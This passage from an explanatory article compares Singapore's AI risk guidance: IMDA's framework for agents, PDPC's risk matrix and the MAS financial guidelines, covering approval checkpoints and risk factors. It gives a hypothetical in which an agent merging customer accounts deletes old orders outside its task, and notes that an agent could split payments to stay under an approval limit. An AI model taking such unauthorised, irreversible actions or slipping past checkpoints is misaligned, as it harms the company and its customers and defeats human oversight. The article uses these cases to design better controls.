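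A checkpoint for unusual behaviour responds to what the agent is doing at the time, which an earlier rating cannot do. A spending checkpoint is easier to set up, but an agent that needs approval for payments over $1,000 can still make 30 payments of $900, so the company should also limit the daily total.

Each checkpoint still depends on the person who approves. IMDA says automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents improve. It advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, train staff to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and audit the approvals. For complicated tasks, it suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, which they can't do without reading it.

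In the May version, IMDA also suggests showing the risk of the action or a confidence score with the request, and having reviewers justify high-risk decisions in writing. It recommends monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are probably the better measure, because they can show that a reviewer approved a plan too quickly to have read it.

### When an agent goes beyond its task

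IMDA calls an agent's actions outside its permitted scope "unauthorised actions". They include acting without asking for an approval that company policy requires. Such actions are hard to account for in a rating made before deployment, because the company rates what it expects the agent to do.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts and gives it the same database access as its engineers. The retailer rates the severity as low because a wrong merge would annoy a customer and staff could undo it. The agent then finds that old orders prevent some merges and deletes those orders.

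The retailer was right about merging, but it never rated deletion because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If it had gone through the factors for agents, it would have checked whether the agent could change data and whether anyone could reverse the changes, and it would have seen the risk. It still wouldn't have known how likely the deletion was, but it didn't need to know that to see that an agent that merges accounts doesn't need permission to delete orders.

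A company can get the same warning from the matrix if it rates everything the agent is able to do, including what the company has told it not to do. PDPC's text doesn't suggest this, and the list would be endless for an agent with full use of a computer. The company would then have to shorten the list by removing permissions before a rating could be useful.

### How the financial regulator rates AI

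Banks and insurers in Singapore have more demanding guidelines to follow. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Institutions have until October 2027 to set up governance, risk assessments and an inventory of their AI, and until October 2028 to put the remaining controls in place.

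In the consultation, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed rating AI by impact, complexity and reliance. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the regulator's earlier recommendations to banks, explains that impact includes effects on customers, the bank and other stakeholders, and that reliance reflects the AI's autonomy and human involvement. Probability is not one of the three factors. Complexity partly substitutes for it, since a complicated system is harder to test, while reliance affects how directly a mistake causes harm.

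The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the final guidelines have institutions consider, among other factors, the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have granted the AI. The regulator says basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter scrutiny and stronger controls. This gives banks guidance on how to treat loans, which was unclear after PDPC dropped its loan comparison in 2020.

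The table compares the factors in the three texts. For the financial guidelines, complexity and reliance come from the 2025 proposal.

| | Matrix, 2020 | Agent framework, 2026 | Financial guidelines, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation rates | A decision about a person or organisation | A use of an agent | A use, system or model |
| How likely harm is | Probability, as one axis | Autonomy, complexity, outside exposure | Complexity and reliance, indirectly |
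| How bad harm is | Severity, as the other axis | Access, powers, reversibility, tolerance for error | Consequences for customers, the institution and others |
| Place of human oversight | The result of the rating | Approval at chosen actions, after other limits | One control among several |

Likelihood and severity still underlie the newer guidance for agents, and the term "human-in-the-loop" is still in use, but the four cells are not. The considerations in PDPC's footnote seem to have lasted better than its grid, since reversibility is now one of the main factors for agents and the feasibility of oversight shaped Dayos's tiers.

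For financial institutions, human oversight is one of several controls, alongside data governance, testing, cybersecurity and monitoring, and the strength of each depends on the risk. The matrix, by contrast, assumes that a higher rating calls only for more human involvement. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* adds that, under the 2025 proposal, institutions would assess both inherent risk, which exists before any controls, and residual risk, which remains after them. Assessing the two separately avoids the circularity of choosing controls from a risk rating that already depends on those controls.

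Considering reliance on the AI could make the rating circular again. If a bank counts an employee's signature as lower reliance, the system's rating may fall whether or not the employee reads anything before signing. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the consultation, mentions reliance on AI "for the final decision" as a consideration in deciding how much transparency a system needs, which could lead to the same mistake. A bank should claim lower reliance only if it can show that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the system and are usually right when they do.

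The financial rules for agents are still incomplete. The Business Times reports that the regulator plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. A bank that wants an agent to make payments before then will therefore have to work out its own checkpoints.
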